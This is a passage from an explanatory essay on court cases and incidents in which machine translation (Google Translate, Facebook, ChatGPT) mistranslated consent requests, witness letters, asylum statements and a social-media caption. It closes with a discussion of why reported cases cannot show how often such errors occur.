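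This second argument has some merit, but an interpreter can ask the officer what "search" means and can notice that the driver is confused. Murguia thought it might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask someone's name or destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when an officer has more reliable options. Wolting admitted that a live interpreter would have been more reliable, but he had not known one was available. Murguia suppressed the evidence, so prosecutors could not use the drugs to prove their case.

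### A nod in Kentucky

In a similar case, *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Judge Griffin, 2025), a federal appeals court reached the opposite result and upheld the search of a car. A Kentucky trooper, Ethan Whitlock, had typed questions into Google Translate and shown the Spanish to the driver, Javier Ceja-Torres, who answered in English. When Whitlock asked for permission to search the car, Ceja-Torres nodded. Whitlock found drugs, and Ceja-Torres received a nine-year sentence.

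The main difference was the driver's behaviour. Whitlock testified that he had used "direct" language and that Ceja-Torres had answered appropriately, and the trial court accepted that the two had talked at length without confusion. The stage of the case also mattered. Murguia was deciding the facts himself, whereas Griffin's court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the government and could overturn the trial court's findings only if they were clearly wrong. The ruling by Griffin's court therefore does not establish that the Spanish was correct.

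In both cases, the losing side lost partly because it lacked evidence about the translation. The government could not show what the driver in Kansas had read, and the driver in Kentucky could not show that what he had read was wrong.

Ceja-Torres's lawyers offered screenshots of Google Translate making mistakes, including one that turned "search" into the Spanish word for "register". Griffin answered that a driver who thought the trooper wanted to register his vehicle would have looked confused. The word was probably *registrar*, which means "register" but is also the usual Spanish verb for a police search. If so, the translation was correct and only looks wrong when translated back into English.

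Griffin's answer also has a weakness. Whitlock had stopped the car partly because a frame covered the registration sticker, so a question about registering the car might not have seemed strange to the driver. The misled museum visitors felt about as confident as those who had read a good translation. A driver who misunderstands a plausible sentence may likewise show no sign of it.

The same verb, *registrar*, came up in a federal court in Pennsylvania in 2021. An officer's app had used it in a request for consent to search, but the prosecutors brought no evidence that it meant "search", and the judge would not assume that it did. He wrote that Google Translate had "an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error" and was not an adequate way to ask for consent, according to Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication*. He still refused to suppress the evidence, a large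 package of fentanyl.

Other courts have accepted *buscar*, which means "look for" and is a poor translation of "search". In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a search after an officer asked *¿Puedo buscar su coche?*, because the car was beside them and nobody needed to look for it. Cruz-Zamora's car was in plain sight too, so the wording alone probably did not decide the Kansas case. The driver's repeated confusion and the missing record of the questions seem to have mattered at least as much.

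### Two bags in Omaha

In another case the disputed word was "bag". In May 2017 an investigator named Kevin Finn became suspicious of a new suitcase beside a bus in Omaha, Nebraska. He found its owner, Adan Garcia-Garcia, in the station and used a phone app to ask to search his *bolsa*. Garcia said yes. *Bolsa* usually means a soft bag, such as a handbag or a grocery bag, and the ordinary word for a suitcase is *maleta*. Garcia had also left a small cloth bag on the bus.

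The two men walked outside, and Garcia gestured toward the bus. Finn pointed to the suitcase instead and asked *¿Permite?* ("May I?"). Garcia raised his hands, and Finn opened the suitcase and found heroin.

Writing for a two-to-one majority in *United States of America v. Adan Garcia-Garcia*, Judge Gruender (2020) upheld the search. Finn had pointed to the ticket for the suitcase when he first said *bolsa*, Garcia had answered the app's simple questions sensibly, and he did not object when Finn opened the suitcase. Judge Kelly dissented, arguing that pointing at a ticket printed in English would not change what *bolsa* means to a Spanish speaker, and that Garcia's gesture toward the bus showed he had the other bag in mind. All three judges had seen the video, but the majority accepted that Garcia nodded at the end, while Kelly wrote that he quickly shook his head.

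Kelly seems right about the first "yes". But the legal question was whether a reasonable officer would have believed that Garcia consented, so what Garcia actually understood was not decisive. A translation can therefore mislead someone without changing the result in court.

The app had seemed to work for simple questions. A few minutes later, after the arrest, Finn tried to use it to explain Garcia's legal rights. Garcia said he could not understand it, and Finn decided they needed an interpreter.

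### Forms left unused

Finn could have used a pre-translated Spanish consent form, but he relied on the app. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, describes a Pennsylvania state trooper who also relied on an app, in December 2018, although he had professionally translated forms in his vehicle. He and the driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate. Some of the driver's long answers produced no translation. Another came out as "you already see the see a bear for the girl", followed by something about a suitcase and a coat.

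A trial court suppressed the evidence from a search of Carmenates's vehicle. A Pennsylvania appeals court affirmed in an opinion by Judge Dubow (2021), concluding that Carmenates had not knowingly, intelligently or voluntarily agreed to the search.

A police force, like a hospital, can pay a translator once for a consent form and reuse it for years. Forms can also contain errors, but they leave a record of the words the driver read. Griffin cites a case in which the court upheld the consent even though the form had the wrong Spanish word for "search".

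### The New York court and the Polish documents

Judges have also used machine translation. In a 2017 dispute between two publishers, *Super Express USA Publishing Corp. v. Spring Publishing Corp.*, the plaintiffs submitted untranslated Polish documents to a court in New York. The court used Google Translate "in order to confirm certain statements" (quoted in Vieira, O'Hagan and O'Sullivan, 2020, *Understanding the societal impacts of machine translation*).

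The court made limited use of machine translation and was open about it. The plaintiffs had chosen to submit documents in Polish and presumably had someone who could read them, so they could have objected to a wrong translation. The check was still weak, because someone who expects a document to support a statement is likely to accept a fluent translation that does so, and may not notice if the software has dropped a qualification. The court could instead have told the plaintiffs to supply a translation.

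Other tribunals have been stricter. Vieira and colleagues report that Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board does not accept machine translation as compliant and has rejected documents for this reason. In 2013, a federal court in California called machine-translated evidence unreliable. Lawyers can be less wary. In a 2019 case, a prisoner tried to withdraw a guilty plea, blaming his first lawyer's poor translations. His new lawyer told the judge that he himself used Google Translate to look up words he did not know.

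### A witness letter translated by ChatGPT

A more recent case was heard by the UK's First-tier Tribunal, which handles immigration appeals. The Home Office had refused a man's claim for protection, and a witness known as YR wrote a letter supporting his appeal. YR said the two had been politically active together in Egypt and the man was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) quotes the tribunal's decision of 5 October 2026.

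The judge, CJ Williams, asked YR how he had produced the letter. YR first said that he had written it with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. Williams then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format" or give it "more neutral wording", and asked whether YR had used ChatGPT. YR replied that he had written the letter himself in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to check that the two versions had the same meaning.

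If YR's account is right, his daughter's check was an informal kind of revision, and better than having an English-speaking friend read the English alone. But as the witness's daughter she was not independent, and nothing suggests that she was a trained translator. The tribunal learned of her check only because the judge asked, whereas a certified translation would have come with a signed statement by the person responsible for it.

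The leftover sentence also casts doubt on how thorough the comparison was. It appeared in the English but presumably had no counterpart in the Arabic, so a comparison that reached the end of the letter should have exposed it. The daughter may have seen it and thought it too obviously stray to matter, or someone may have pasted it into the letter after she had finished. The solicitors who filed the letter also missed it, although finding it did not require any Arabic. Williams called it "unfortunate" that the tribunal had to notice the sentence. He also regretted that YR, who was due to testify in person, had not supplied a proper witness statement with a signed declaration that it was true.

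Mr Lack, the lawyer opposing the appeal, argued that YR's evidence went further than the man's own account of his political involvement. Nobody argued that the letter deserved less weight because ChatGPT had translated it, but a translation could create or widen the kind of gap Mr Lack described. If the Arabic word translated as "distinguished" was closer to "respected", the English would make the man sound more important than YR had claimed. There is no sign that this happened, but an independent translator with the Arabic letter could have checked.

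The decision gives little guidance on how far judges should trust a ChatGPT translation, because nobody raised the question and First-tier decisions do not bind other tribunals. It does show how much detection depended on luck, since the judge would have had no obvious reason to ask about software if YR had deleted one sentence.

### Names and pronouns in asylum claims

Small errors can be especially damaging in asylum cases, because officials compare what applicants write with what they say in interviews. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that a US court had rejected the asylum claim of a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan. She had said in interviews that she experienced an event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A translator who later reviewed the papers found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

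The court had relied on the English statement, in which the software's error looked like a contradiction by the applicant. The translator found the error only after the refusal, and the discovery did not in itself reverse the decision.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported similar complaints that year. Machine translation had turned names into months of the year. In one woman's account of abuse, it had translated *mi jefe*, which can be slang for "my father", as "my boss", and her lawyers did not realize that the abuser was her father.

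These reports come from translators who help refugees, not from published judgments. The translators could read both languages, so they are good witnesses to the errors. They are less reliable on how much an error contributed to a refusal, since judges often have several reasons for disbelieving someone. Vieira and colleagues add one case from legal research, in which a US asylum seeker's credibility came into question after the application form included machine translations.

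Using machine translation can count against an applicant even when the translation is accurate. Vieira and colleagues found Canadian immigration cases in which officials took a couple's use of machine translation as a sign that their relationship might not be genuine.

### The arrest over a greeting

In October 2017, a Palestinian builder in the West Bank posted a photo of himself on Facebook beside a bulldozer at work. His Arabic caption meant "good morning", but Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours, according to rpstranslations, citing news reports from the time.

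The photograph made the false threat believable, even though context often helps readers notice a mistranslation. Attackers had previously used bulldozers as weapons. Comparing the Hebrew and English versions would not have helped much either, because both were violent. The police relied on the translation, and reportedly no officer who read Arabic looked at the caption before the arrest.

Any Arabic reader could easily have caught this error, since the original was on the same page. The police released the man within hours, once the mistake was discovered, and Facebook apologised. The consequences might have lasted longer if the caption had been a private message in a language that few people nearby could read.

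### The search for documented harm to patients

Documented injuries from machine-translated medical texts are much harder to find. Vieira and colleagues reviewed publications and official documents up to March 2019 and found no case in which machine translation was the documented cause of unsuitable medical advice or another serious healthcare problem.

A well-known medical example comes from a test in which a system translated "your child is fitting", meaning that the child is having a seizure, into Swahili as "your child is dead". In one case report, doctors in Portugal successfully treated a Ukrainian-speaking patient with psychotic episodes by communicating through machine translation.

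The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence of safety. Vieira and colleagues searched in English, looked at only the first 200 Google Scholar results for each broad search, and based their analysis on 45 sources. They were studying how people used and perceived the software, not reviewing hospital complaints or negligence claims. Their review also predates the language models that hospitals now use, so it cannot show whether anyone has documented an injury since.

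Even a thorough search might find few cases. If a patient's kidneys got worse after a mistranslated instruction to keep taking the kidney medicine, the doctors would probably blame the disease, since the kidneys were already failing. Somebody would discover the real cause only by asking what the patient had been taking, finding the translated page and having a bilingual person read it. If the hospital then settled a claim, it might keep the details private.

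### Why reported cases cannot give an error rate

Reported cases, like the news coverage that Wang collected, leave out the translations that worked, so they cannot show how often the software fails. The share of these American searches that courts upheld is also not a sound estimate of the chance that a translated consent is valid.

Drivers usually challenge a search only if the police found something, so court decisions leave out many searches that followed a bad translation. Suppose, as an invented example, that police search 1,000 cars after a badly translated question and find drugs in 50. At most about 50 drivers have a reason to ask a court to suppress the evidence. The other 950 may have been just as confused, but a court is unlikely to examine the translations they were given.

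Reports also over-represent errors that are easy to notice. The table uses invented figures for two kinds of error that are equally common.

| | Absurd errors | Plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 100 |
| Errors someone notices | 60 | 5 |
| Errors reported, if one in ten of those noticed becomes public | 6 | 0.5 |

Someone who read only the reports would think absurd errors were 12 times as common. Plausible errors are also the ones people act on, so the published cases are likely to omit much of the worst damage. For example, the judge in the UK tribunal noticed a sentence in the letter that obviously did not belong, but would probably have missed a wrong adjective in the middle of it.

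Court decisions and incident reports can also make the software look worse than it is, because they tend to leave out successes. A trooper's successful use of an app to ask where a driver is going rarely comes up in an appeal, and interpreters' blogs collect failures for readers who compete with the software. Unnoticed errors have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

To estimate how often the software makes errors, a police force or hospital would have to save the original text and its translation every time staff used it, then have a bilingual reviewer read a random sample, including exchanges that seemed to go well. In the Kansas case, the judge would have known what the driver was agreeing to if even one question and its translation had been saved.
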